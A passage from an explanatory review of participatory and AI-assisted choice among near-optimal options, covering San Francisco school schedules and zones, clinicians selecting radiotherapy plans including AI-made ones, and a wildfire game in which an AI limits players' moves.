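The claim that all 133 schools changed their schedules may be correct because every school got a weekly early-release day, but not every start time changed. SFUSD's announcement lists 48 schools that kept their start time, 64 that shifted it by up to 50 minutes and 15 that shifted it by an hour or more.

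Before the schedule took effect, the district expected it to save about $3 million a year on transport. The researchers put the savings at nearly $5.5 million. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30.

### What families thought of the new times

In spring 2022, after most of a school year with the new times, the district sent a three-minute survey to families and staff. The survey asked which of the three start times people preferred, how much start times mattered when they chose a school, and how well the current times were working (SFUSD, 2022).

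Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 people, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Patel (2023) counts 6,304 responses in *Surprise?*, a student poster about the results. The 27,000 are probably the people who received the survey, and if so, about 23% replied. Response rates varied between schools, from under 10% to almost 50%.

On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, only slightly better than neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether parents got the time they wanted:

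| Start time at the child's school | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parent's first choice | 4.09 |
| Parent's second choice | 2.73 |
| Parent's third choice | 1.84 |

These averages give a rough idea of how many people got their first choice. An overall average of 3.26 means that 39% did if everyone else got their second choice, or 63% if everyone else got their third. The true share is probably between these limits, both of which are above the 33% that a lottery would achieve. But some parents may have come to prefer the time they already had, or have picked a school partly for its start time.

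Average satisfaction also differed by race, at 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. Patel reweighted the results to match the makeup of the district, and the overall average hardly changed. The mix of respondents is therefore less likely to have distorted the result, although people with strong opinions may still have been more likely to reply.

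The survey can't show that the interactive method caused the approval, because there was no earlier survey to compare it with and no similar district that had used a single optimised schedule. The survey also left out families at separate middle and high schools, whose children the state law was meant to help.

The 48 schools that kept their start times offer a partial comparison for judging whether the change itself lowered parents' satisfaction. Patel's results suggest that it did, since satisfaction fell by about 0.03 points for each minute that a school's start moved later. At that rate, a 40-minute delay would lower satisfaction by about 1.2 points. However, the district did not choose at random which schools to move, so other differences between the schools could explain part of the drop.

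### Why Boston withdrew its schedule

Boston's 2017 attempt used many of the same ideas and involved two of the same researchers. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes choosing start times to limit bus costs while balancing other objectives, including student health. K-12 Dive reports that about three-quarters of the city's high school students would have had a more suitable start time under the plan.

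Boston Public Schools had consulted people beforehand. Its slides describe in-person meetings and a survey answered by the parents of about 7,500 students and by 2,100 staff. But people were commenting on start times in general, and they then saw one finished schedule with a specific time for their own child's school. Parents, community groups and city councillors protested, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the Boston School Committee unanimously approved it.

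This is a weakness of asking for preferences in the abstract. A parent can support later starts for teenagers and still be furious when a younger child's school changes its start time from 8:30 to 7:30. A set of alternative schedules would have shown how much more it would cost to avoid the most unpopular changes.

Drossman and colleagues attribute Boston's failure to people feeling excluded from the process. Martin worked on both projects and so knows them well, but he also has an interest in the explanation that favours the newer tool. San Francisco had other advantages:

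- California law required later starts for older students, whereas no state had such a law in 2017.
- San Francisco's schools had not used their normal schedules for more than a year because of the pandemic, while Boston's start times had been in place for decades.
- San Francisco's schools had previously started at about 19 different times, so there was an obvious case for simplifying them.

The law and the pandemic seem at least as important as the spreadsheet. The first schedule most San Francisco families saw was probably a finished one, as in Boston. The spreadsheet could still have helped indirectly by letting officials who knew the schools reject schedules that would have caused an outcry. There is much stronger evidence that it helped officials find a schedule they wanted than that it won over the public.

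### Replacing the spreadsheet with a conversation

Drossman and colleagues later tested whether a language model could do the researchers' job. They reduced the problem to ten schools, which still left 59,049 possible schedules, and used other language models to play parents, principals and administrators. Each simulated person scored schedules with a hidden formula but made requests in ordinary language, such as asking that a school not start too early.

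Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated people reached their best possible schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they had to explain everything in one message. Systems with tools built for school scheduling did better than general chatbots, which sometimes made unnoticed modelling errors. The gap narrowed with newer models.

The result is a good reason to let people respond to proposals instead of asking for all their requirements at the start. But each simulated person's preferences followed a fixed formula, as in the simulated test for Portugal, so the experiment measures how well a conversation brings out preferences that already exist. It can't show how often real parents would change their minds after seeing a schedule, or whether they would be right to do so.

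### School zones with no map that meets every goal

The district's other project concerns which elementary school a child attends. Since 2011, families had ranked schools anywhere in the city, and an algorithm had assigned places using those rankings and the district's priorities. In 2018 the Board of Education voted to replace this system, which had left schools segregated and families frustrated. The board wanted more diverse schools, shorter journeys and more predictable assignments.

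These goals conflict because San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022) found that the district could meet its diversity targets and keep citywide choice, but the average journey would grow from 1.39 to 1.91 miles. In December 2020 the Board instead approved zones of several schools each, without setting their boundaries. Families would choose among the general programmes in their zone.

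Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, describe a model for drawing them. It assigns small areas of the city to zones and minimises the number of neighbouring areas that end up in different zones, which keeps the zones compact. Most of the district's goals enter as constraints. For example, with p for the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price school meals, every zone must satisfy:

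|p(zone) − p(district)| ≤ α

The threshold α sets how far a zone may differ from the district average. Jeloudar and colleagues found that people understood thresholds they could tighten or loosen much better than weights in a formula.

In an earlier version of the paper, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo report that the district's ideal constraints, such as exact racial balance, left no feasible map. A small example shows how this can happen. Four equally large neighbourhoods lie in a row, and 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their students qualify for the meals. The district wants two connected zones of two neighbourhoods each. The only possible map joins the first two and the last two, giving zones with 70% and 30%. Both are 20 percentage points from the average of 50%, so no map is feasible if α is smaller than that. Pairing the two outer neighbourhoods would give both zones 50%, but the outer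 zone would not be connected.

Someone can reasonably ask for zones that are balanced, connected and equal in size, and learn only from the maps that these goals conflict. The computer can't determine which goal to give up. A parent who worries about segregation might accept a disconnected zone, while one whose child walks to school might not.

### How staff searched for acceptable maps

The search starts from a map that satisfies loose constraints. Participants tighten the thresholds until no map meets them all, keep the last map that did, and then decide what to loosen before trying again. The aim is to collect maps that are good in different ways and to help participants learn what they will accept. Unlike the energy studies, this method does not define a single optimum and allow slack around it.

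District staff used this process to build 242 maps and then narrowed them to 25. One staff member first looked through all the maps and removed those with awkward shapes or with zones divided by highways, parks or hills. This caught problems that the constraints had missed, but it also gave one person's judgment a great deal of influence. A second person could easily have reviewed the maps separately and discussed any disagreements with the first.

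Staff then kept only maps in the top quarter for total score and in the top half for each of diversity, proximity and predictability, so an outstanding diversity score couldn't make up for a proximity score in the bottom half. The Bochum stakeholders had also objected to letting high scores on some criteria fully offset low scores on others, but a cut-off at the halfway point rejects even maps that narrowly miss it.

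Focus groups had a simpler task. Participants looked at three maps at a time, for about ten minutes, and saw six to nine in total. District staff had picked these maps to cover the widest possible range of designs. Participants answered questions about deal-breakers, effects on their communities and creative solutions to any problems. The groups included parent leaders, the city's transit agency and former assignment staff, and they also helped choose the measures for the search.

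A more detailed dashboard worked much less well. A few staff members who were used to data could choose maps with it, but most others who tried it found the amount of information overwhelming. This fits the Swiss experiment in which people understood four fixed scenarios better than a tool with 13 sliders.

Jeloudar and colleagues also built a prototype that lets people type requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into a constraint, and the solver looks for a new map to display. Users don't have to wait for a researcher, but the team has yet to test the prototype with a broad group of users. A wrong translation could be hard to spot because the new map may look reasonable. Showing the constraint in plain words before running the solver would let the user correct it.

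### Six large zones or eighteen small ones

Jeloudar and colleagues used families' past choices to simulate where students would go to school under different maps. Here a high-poverty school is one where the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price meals is at least 15% above the district average, and underserved students are those who are African American, Latino or Pacific Islander.

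| Result | Current system | 6 zones | 18 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to school, miles | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Students within half a mile of school | 36.0% | 31.2% | 36.5% |
| Number of high-poverty schools | 12.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| Underserved students in those schools | 18.5% | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Students given one of their top three choices | 87.9% | 80.4% | 74.9% |

Large zones improve diversity because each can include both richer and poorer neighbourhoods. In the earlier version of the paper, only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of underserved students in them.

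The 18-zone option looks weak in the table. It shortens the average journey by about a tenth of a mile, but it makes segregation worse than it is now and restricts choice the most. Its main other advantage is predictability, since a family with only a few possible schools has a better idea of where its child will go. The table doesn't measure predictability, so it understates the appeal of small zones to parents who care mainly about certainty.

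The district planned to introduce zones in 2024–25, then postponed them to 2026–27. Jeloudar and colleagues report a further delay because of "district circumstances". The staff's shortlist was not a final decision, and wider public involvement still had no settled timetable.

The same district adopted new start times about four months after asking for help. Start times are less divisive than zones and had a legal deadline, which again suggests that the spreadsheet was only part of the reason they were adopted. A good set of maps can show the Board what it would have to give up, but the Board had already postponed the argument over those trade-offs once by approving zones without boundaries.

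### Choosing from options that someone else has set

Robertson and Salehi argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) that ranking a fixed set of options gives people only a limited say, using San Francisco's old school assignment system as their example. Families could rank every elementary school in the city, but they could not explain their rankings or ask for something that no school offered. Some listed schools were also not realistic options for parents who lacked a car, a suitable bus route or the time for a long commute.

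Robertson and Salehi's example of a missing option comes from the African American Parent Advisory Council, which objected that children had to leave their own communities to reach good schools. The council asked for high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, a request parents could not express by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi add that schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

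*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) supports the criticism with interviews of 13 parents, online discussions and application data for 4,594 children. The interviews are better evidence that the system was confusing than of how it affected the poorest families. All 12 parents who gave their background lived in households where someone had a university degree, and only one reported a low income.

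The objection applies strongly to the start times. Officials could add constraints, but the survey asked families only about the three times already in use. A parent who needed 8:15 could not ask for it, and one who wanted more bus routes could not say that better service was worth more than the savings. The district had a good reason to fix three times, because doing so made it possible to share buses, but it could still have asked families about that limit before choosing a schedule.

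The zone project did more to meet the objection. Focus groups suggested new kinds of constraints, and the language-model tool would let people add their own. People were also choosing a shared plan they could discuss, whereas under the old system each family ranked schools separately. But the maps produced so far reflect only the preferences of district staff.

New constraints also can't add options that a model has no variables for, such as the coal and nuclear power that residents of Longyearbyen asked for. One version of the zone model can move special education programmes between schools, partly because the district spends $26 million a year on buses for students who need these programmes. But it keeps the total number of programmes of each type fixed, so none of its maps can include the new programmes that the parent council requested.

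Robertson and Salehi propose letting people comment on the rules of a system as well as its results, and giving families the kind of analysis that officials already use. SFUSD said it could use the money saved on buses to support students directly. A good first step would have been to ask families whether they wanted new programmes, better bus routes or something else.

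## Radiotherapy: clinicians choose among treatment plans

Radiotherapy uses beams of radiation to destroy a tumour. The beams usually come from several directions and overlap at the tumour, but they pass through healthy tissue on the way. A treatment plan sets the direction, shape and strength of each beam, and each patient needs their own. In some hospitals, a doctor now chooses the plan from a set of alternatives, which may include plans made by AI. Unlike the residents who tried sliders in Longyearbyen, these doctors know the subject well, and their patients receive the plans they choose.

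### Why a treatment plan has no single optimum

A high dose to the tumour makes a cure more likely, while a low dose to nearby organs reduces side effects. These goals conflict when an organ lies against the region that needs treatment. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) describes patients who needed 66.6 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to the area where their prostate had been. The target, which included a margin of 4 to 8 millimetres, was right beside the rectum and bladder.

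Four invented plans for such a patient show the conflict:

| Plan | Share of target getting the full dose | Share of rectum getting over 65 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 18% |
| B | 95% | 12% |
| C | 90% | 7% |
| D | 94% | 14% |

Plan D is worse than plan B on both measures. The choice between A, B and C depends on how the doctor weighs the risk of the cancer returning against the risk of bowel damage. A patient who already has bowel disease might be better off with C.

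A, B and C are all on the Pareto frontier. No single objective ranks them, so there is no slack to set, but the doctor faces much the same problem as a planner choosing among several near-optimal plans. Real cases also have more goals. Plans for the brain tumour patients in the same study needed about 15, to protect organs such as the brainstem, eyes and optic nerves.

In conventional planning, a specialist planner gives each goal a weight and the computer solves:

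minimise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here x describes the beams and each f is a penalty for missing one goal. The planner looks at the result, changes the weights and tries again. Müller and colleagues point out that the doctor often doesn't see the dose until the plan is finished. By then the planner may have spent a long time on a compromise that the doctor would not have chosen.

### Choosing with sliders

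Multi-criteria planning computes many compromises in advance and lets the doctor explore them. In the version that Müller and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. A planner chooses the beam directions and loads a template with the goals and some loose limits on dose.
2. The computer optimises different weighted combinations of the goals. With n goals it needs at least n + 1 plans, and the software normally makes about 4n, or 36 for a prostate case with nine goals.
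3. The doctor moves sliders, one for each goal. The program blends the stored plans and redraws the dose on the patient's scan in real time.
4. Once the doctor has settled on a blend, the program converts it into instructions for the machine and recalculates the dose.
5. The doctor checks the final version and approves it.

Blending works because doses add up, as costs do in a mix of energy plans, but measures such as the share of an organ getting more than 65 Gy don't add up this way. Suppose one plan gives 70 Gy to the left half of an organ and 10 Gy to the right half, and another does the reverse. Each plan gives half the organ more than 65 Gy, but an even mix gives 40 Gy everywhere, so no part of the organ gets more than 65 Gy. The program therefore has to calculate these measures from the blended dose instead of averaging the two plans' scores.

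The conversion in step 4 can change the dose. Some machines deliver radiation through a series of fixed openings, and a blend of many plans would need too many openings. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (2012) proposes converting the stored plans before blending them and limiting each blend to a few of them. Müller and colleagues used software that blends converted plans in this way, which reduces the change in dose, but the doctor still needs to see the final dose.

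Other systems show separate plans instead of sliders. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2026), in *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface*, tested one for cervical cancer, which doctors can treat by temporarily placing a radioactive source inside the body. Each plan appears as a dot on a chart, with tumour coverage on one axis and organ sparing on the other. The score on each axis is the plan's worst result among several official aims:

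coverage score = smallest value of (dose achieved − dose aimed for)

If a plan beats two aims by 4 Gy and 3 Gy but misses a third by 1 Gy, it scores −1. Good results on some aims can't make up for a miss on another, which is roughly what the stakeholders in Bochum wanted.

Clinicians found plans optimised only for the official aims unacceptable because of where some of the dose fell. The developers turned these objections into a third group of aims. Missing objectives are a problem in radiotherapy too, but specialists can often spot them by looking at the whole dose distribution.

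The display opens on the plan with the most even balance between coverage and sparing. This default is sensible, but the my2050 experiment suggests that it could influence which plan clinicians choose.

### Faster planning, but not clearly better choices

Multi-criteria planning saves planners time. Craft and colleagues showed in 2012 that it could produce good plans for brain and pancreatic cancers more efficiently. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a later comparison for stomach cancer, reports a median of 37 minutes of active planning with the multi-criteria method and 91 with the conventional one. The multi-criteria plans gave a slightly less even dose within the target.

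The evidence on quality is more mixed. Dickhoff and colleagues had a clinical team use their system to make new plans for ten previously treated patients. In blinded comparisons, reviewers preferred the new plan for eight patients, although the difference was clinically relevant for only four.

Müller and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Doctors used sliders to make plans for 22 former patients. Two weeks later, they compared these plans with the ones the hospital had used, without knowing which was which.

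| Who compared the plans | Preferred the doctor's plan | Preferred the hospital's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain: the doctor who made the plan | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate: the doctor who made the plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate: another doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When doctors had a preference, they chose the hospital's plan over their own 12 times out of 17. This could be due to chance. Planners had also used multi-criteria software to make the hospital's plans, so the study compares doctors with planners as users of the sliders, not two planning methods. Still, if the sliders reliably helped doctors find the plans they wanted, the doctors should have preferred those plans two weeks later. Inexperience may partly explain why they often didn't, since their time per prostate plan fell from 13 minutes in the first half of the study to 7 in the second.

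*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (2013) describes a dispute over whether doctors should make this choice for each patient. Critics prefer fixed priorities because they make treatment more consistent, while supporters reply that each patient's anatomy and medical history are different. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, a more recent study of head and neck cancer, concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether sliders lead to better decisions.

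### How often clinicians agree

Some evidence supports the critics' concern about consistency. For *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (2021), Cagni, Botti and colleagues asked five oncologists and four medical physicists in one Italian department to score the same 65 plans from 1 to 7. A typical pair of raters gave the same score to only 28% of the plans, compared with 14% for random scoring.

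They agreed on whether a plan was acceptable 78.5% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because a typical clinician rejected about 19% of the plans, and two people who each rejected 19% at random would agree 69% of the time.

Two of the nine clinicians rescored all the plans at least a month later. They gave exactly the same score to only 52% and 40% of the plans, but they agreed with their earlier judgment of whether a plan was acceptable for 97% and 86%. Individual clinicians seem to have a fairly stable idea of what is acceptable, but not all share the same standard.

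Clinicians are less consistent when they choose between plans. In *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, three oncologists faced the same choices twice. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect consistency, they scored 0.25, 0.25 and −0.13. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three physicians all chose the same plan only half the time. They also marked organs that they thought could get less radiation, and 83% of the marked organs had a mark from only one physician.

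Some of this variation may be harmless, since a doctor who sees two almost equally good plans has no strong reason to pick the same one each time. But it means the treatment a patient gets depends partly on which doctor chooses. Having a second doctor choose independently would show which cases are close. A better set of plans also helps. Cagni and colleagues found that clinicians rejected about 4% of the best automated plans, compared with 15% of the plans the hospital had used.

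Clinicians don't fully agree on what the screen should show. *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making* (2026) reports interviews with eight radiation oncologists. Four found one proposed measure hard to interpret or not specific enough, and the other four thought it useful for some trade-offs.

### Toronto: the same choice with and without a patient waiting

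The best evidence on whether simulated choices predict real ones comes from a study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, which Chris McIntosh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Their algorithm learned from high-quality plans for 99 earlier prostate cancer patients. For each new patient, it found the most similar earlier patients and used their plans to create a new one.

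The hospital's account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), describes how oncologists compared an AI plan with a human-made plan for each patient, without being told which was which. They judged whether each plan was acceptable and selected the one they would use. In the first phase, the 50 patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. In the second, another 50 similar patients were about to start treatment, and each would get the selected plan.

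The first two rows below come from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, and the third comes from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report of a talk by one of the researchers.

| Result | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI plans judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| AI plans selected | 83% | 61% |
| AI plans selected when they were the better plan | 92% | 71% |

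Across both phases, oncologists judged 89% of the AI plans acceptable and selected 72%. The 22-point fall in selection between the phases is probably too large to be chance alone, but its size is uncertain because each phase had only 50 patients. A simple calculation gives a plausible range of about 5 to 39 points.

The AI's plans do not seem to have got worse. According to UroToday, they were better than the human-made ones in about 80% of cases in both phases. If that figure is right, the drop from 92% to 71% in the third row accounts for about 17 of the 22 points. The researchers likewise concluded that the main cause was a change in the doctors' perceptions and preferences.

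One explanation is familiarity. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Thomas Purdie, a senior member of the team, said that when the two plans were similar in quality, doctors chose the kind they had used before. That makes sense for close calls, but doctors also passed over more of the plans that reviewers had judged better.

Doctors' suspicions about where a plan came from may have added to the effect. They did not know whether a human or the AI had made each plan, but UroToday reports that they tended to think a human had made the one they selected, even when the AI had. A doctor who thought an unusual plan looked machine-made might have accepted it in a simulation but not for a patient.

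Caution about unfamiliar plans seems the most likely cause, and it is not necessarily a mistake. Doctors have seen how patients do after the usual kind of plan, and a plan can score better by a margin too small to matter to a patient. However, the two phases also involved different patients, and the number of oncologists rose from seven to nine. A cleaner test would have one doctor choose a plan for a patient's actual treatment while a colleague chose between the same two plans as an exercise.

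This result is a reason for caution about the hypothetical choices in most other studies of alternatives. The oncologists knew their field well and were choosing between two plans, yet their choices changed when the treatment was real. Members of the public who design a hypothetical energy system could easily change their choices more if it were going to be built.

Doctors later chose AI plans more often. UroToday reports that by 2022 the hospital had used AI planning for more than 100 further patients, and doctors had selected an AI plan about 80% of the time. The increase may reflect growing trust, but doctors were also now offered two AI plans for each patient. If they were offered one human-made plan as well, choosing at random would have selected an AI plan 67% of the time.

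### AI plans in clinics since then

Results vary widely among later studies in which doctors chose plans for actual treatment. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AI plans for brain tumours at the same Toronto hospital. For each of 61 patients, doctors chose between one AI plan and one or two human-made plans. They selected the AI plan for 22 patients (36%), almost exactly what random picking would give, so neither source had a clear advantage. The AI plans took about 46 minutes less to make.

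In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026), doctors at Heidelberg University Hospital preferred conventional plans made by people to fully automated ones. The automated workflow covered the whole process, including outlining the target and organs. Doctors chose the conventional plan for 11 of 22 patients and the automated plan for four, considered the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. Their main objection was that the automated targets were too small, so the result reflects the quality of the outlines more than the AI's ability to arrange beams.

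*Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* reports an early trial of a system based on multi-criteria optimisation, in which doctors selected the automated plan in 97% of cases. Real stakes therefore don't always deter doctors from choosing an automated plan, and they may matter less when one plan is obviously better.

When AI planning is in routine use, doctors often no longer have two plans to compare. At Groningen's university hospital, AI drafts the plans for throat cancer patients, and a planner then spends about two hours improving each one. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 78 patients over 28 months. Editing raised the number of plans with enough dose to the lymph nodes from 61 to 69, and to the main target from 71 to 73. The estimated risks of swallowing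 problems and dry mouth fell by less than half a percentage point. Doctors accepted all 78 edited plans, including ten that narrowly missed a dose goal.

*Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) presents a debate between two medical physicists about whether this editing is worthwhile. Carlos Cardenas wants systems that get most plans right the first time, so that people can concentrate on exceptions and final approval. Joseph Harms argues that planners who regularly adjust AI plans learn how the system fails and check its work more carefully. Both cite a breast cancer study in which 74% of the AI plans met every goal at first and 86% did after small changes. Planners also changed 35% of the plans that already met every goal. Harms thinks these changes reflect judgement that the numbers don't capture, while Cardenas considers them unnecessary variation. Blinded comparisons of those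 plans before and after editing would help settle the question.

AI is also automating more of the planning process. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* describes AI agents that make plans on their own. In its examples, some organs receive lower doses than in the clinical plans. Lower doses alone don't show that doctors would choose these plans, since the Toronto doctors sometimes turned down the better plan.

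### What others can check about the choice

After a doctor chooses a plan, others can test much of it. In the brain tumour study, a physicist and a second planner reviewed each selected plan. Staff then delivered it to a phantom, a test object with radiation detectors, and compared the measured dose with the planned dose. Every selected AI plan passed without changes. An energy planner has no similar way to test a power system before building it.

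These tests show whether the machine will deliver the plan, but not whether it is right for the patient. In the Heidelberg study, for example, doctors rated the automated plans' coverage of the target as good for all 22 patients, compared with 19 for the conventional plans. But each plan had its own target, and the automated ones were typically about a fifth smaller. A plan can cover its target perfectly and still miss part of the tumour if the target is too small. None of the selected plans failed the later tests, but Neugebauer and colleagues insist that a doctor must still review every automated target.

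Groningen added checks that do not rely on the AI. A separate statistical tool estimates what dose each organ should get, and a doctor, a planner and a physicist go through the plan image by image. For every fifth patient, a planner also makes a complete plan by hand for a blinded comparison. This lets the hospital notice if the AI's plans get worse, even though most patients no longer have a human-made plan for comparison.

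The doctors can also reject every plan, whereas players in the wildfire game have to take one of the actions the AI allows. Tsang and colleagues asked doctors which plans were acceptable as well as which they preferred, so doctors could reject even their favorite of the three. Rejecting a plan is easier when a replacement is quick to make. At Heidelberg, conventional preparation averaged 87 minutes and automated preparation took nine, so a doctor who corrects a badly drawn target can soon review a new plan.

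## The wildfire game: an AI narrows the actions a person may take

The wildfire game comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, an October 2025 study by Eleni Straitouri, Stratis Tsirtsis, Ander Artola Velasco and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez. People who chose from the AI's action sets did far better than people playing on their own, and slightly better than the AI.

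The system offers near-optimal alternatives for each move rather than for a whole plan. It grew out of research on the simpler task of choosing the right label for an image.

### Prediction sets

A classifier is a program that assigns labels, such as "cat" or "truck", to images or other items. It normally gives only the most likely label, and a person then has to decide whether to believe it. It can instead give a prediction set, which contains several plausible labels, and the person picks one of them.

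Researchers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction. They might take 99 images with known labels and list the probability that the classifier assigned to each correct label. If the 90th-highest probability is 15%, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. An image that the classifier rates as 60% cat, 25% dog and 10% bear gets a set of two labels, cat and dog, while one rated as 97% cat gets only one. The correct label will be in the set at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new images resemble the original 99.

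Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about images in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. In one version, participants had to choose a label from the set. In another, they could also click "Other" and pick any label. Accuracy was higher with the forced choice at every competitive setting.

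An exit only helps people who know when to use it. Suppose a participant labels 100 images, and the set contains the correct label for 95 of them. The participant uses the exit on three images whose correct label is missing and gets two of them right. They also use it on seven images whose correct label is in the set, and get four wrong that they would otherwise have gotten right. Their overall accuracy falls by two percentage points.

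Other experiments have been less favourable to the combination of person and machine. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks: recognising objects, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names. In all three, people gave more correct answers with conformal sets, which contain more labels when the classifier is less certain, than with fixed sets of three labels. For emotions, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed ones, but the classifier alone scored 67.2%. The classifier also beat assisted people at classifying names. It did worse than them only at recognising objects, where even unassisted people beat it.

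Participants in that trial could answer outside the set. In the emotion task they chose from it 92% of the time, which matches how often it contained the correct label. They may still have answered outside the set when it contained the correct label, and their lower accuracy suggests that they often picked a wrong label from the set too.

A test with a newer AI model found a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 122. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also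 tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

These results are fairly typical. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Prediction sets may be difficult to use partly because they leave out useful information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use one is "underdefined". For example, a set containing cat and dog could mean that both are equally likely or that cat is three times as likely as dog, and a sensible person would want to know which.

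### The ε rule

Labelling one image has no effect on the next, but putting out one fire changes where the others spread. The wildfire system therefore uses an AI that estimates the eventual result of each action. It rescales these estimates so that the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An action other than the best is in the action set if:

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the margin below the best score, and W is a small random boost. The best action is always in the set.

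The table shows how this works without the boost, for five burning tiles on a map. The expected losses are invented.

| Tile to put out | Expected loss, in tiles | Score | Allowed at ε = 0.10 | Allowed at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20.5 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 22.0 | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| D | 27.0 | 0.30 | No | No |
| E | 30.0 | 0 | No | No |

If ε is 0, the player can only choose A, so the AI is effectively playing alone. If ε is 1, the player can choose any tile and gets no help from the AI. Between these values, a larger ε gives the player more choice but less protection from bad moves.

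The boost makes the set change gradually as ε increases. Without it, tile C would be missing at ε = 0.199 and present at 0.200. In the experiment the boost averaged about 0.008, so at ε = 0.19 the set would include C about a third of the time.

The margin resembles the slack in an energy model, but it is a share of the gap between the best and worst actions, not of the lowest cost. When little is at stake, it can therefore rule out actions that are almost as good as the best one. If expected losses at some point range only from 5.0 to 5.5 tiles, an action that scores 0.80 loses a tenth of a tile more than the best one. With ε at 0.10 the player can't take it, although the same ε allows tile B in the table, which loses half a tile more than the best choice. The researchers suggest letting ε vary with the situation, which could correct this.

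Slack also limits the cost of a whole plan, whereas ε limits only the loss from each move. Each estimate assumes the best possible play afterwards, so small losses can add up. A player who gives up half a tile on each of 20 turns will lose ten more tiles by the end.

Similar systems existed before the wildfire game. In a web navigation game described in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014), people who chose among near-optimal actions did better than either people or the computer alone. In Reddy's *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the computer discarded actions valued below a threshold and, without showing the user a menu, took the remaining action closest to the user's input.

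### Finding a good ε from play

The best ε depends on how people play, so nobody can calculate it in advance. The researchers treated the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best by playing them, and here each value of ε is a machine and each game is one play. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people play four games at each midpoint, 0.25 and 0.75.
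2. Drop any interval whose average result is far below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with 16 games at each midpoint in the next round, 64 in the one after, and so on.
4. When the planned number of games runs out, return the midpoint with the best average result.

Testing only midpoints makes sense if similar values of ε give similar results. The researchers proved that, thanks to the random boost, there is a constant L for which:

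|average result at ε − average result at ε′| ≤ L × |ε − ε′|

With the experiment's settings, the proven value of L exceeds a million, which is too large to be useful in practice. The experiment used L = 150 instead, which assumes that changing ε by 0.01 changes the average result by at most 1.5 tiles. That seems plausible for this game, but the proof does not establish it.

The researchers ran the algorithm on the recorded results after people had finished playing. It found the best ε in fewer games than a search that tested all values equally. One run still used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused recorded games. A fire service could not learn this way from real fires, since many crews would be working with a bad value of ε.

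The player acts alone at ε = 1 and the AI acts alone at ε = 0, so the best ε can't do worse on average than either. The experiment was needed to show whether some value in between does better, and by how much.

### 16,000 simulated fires

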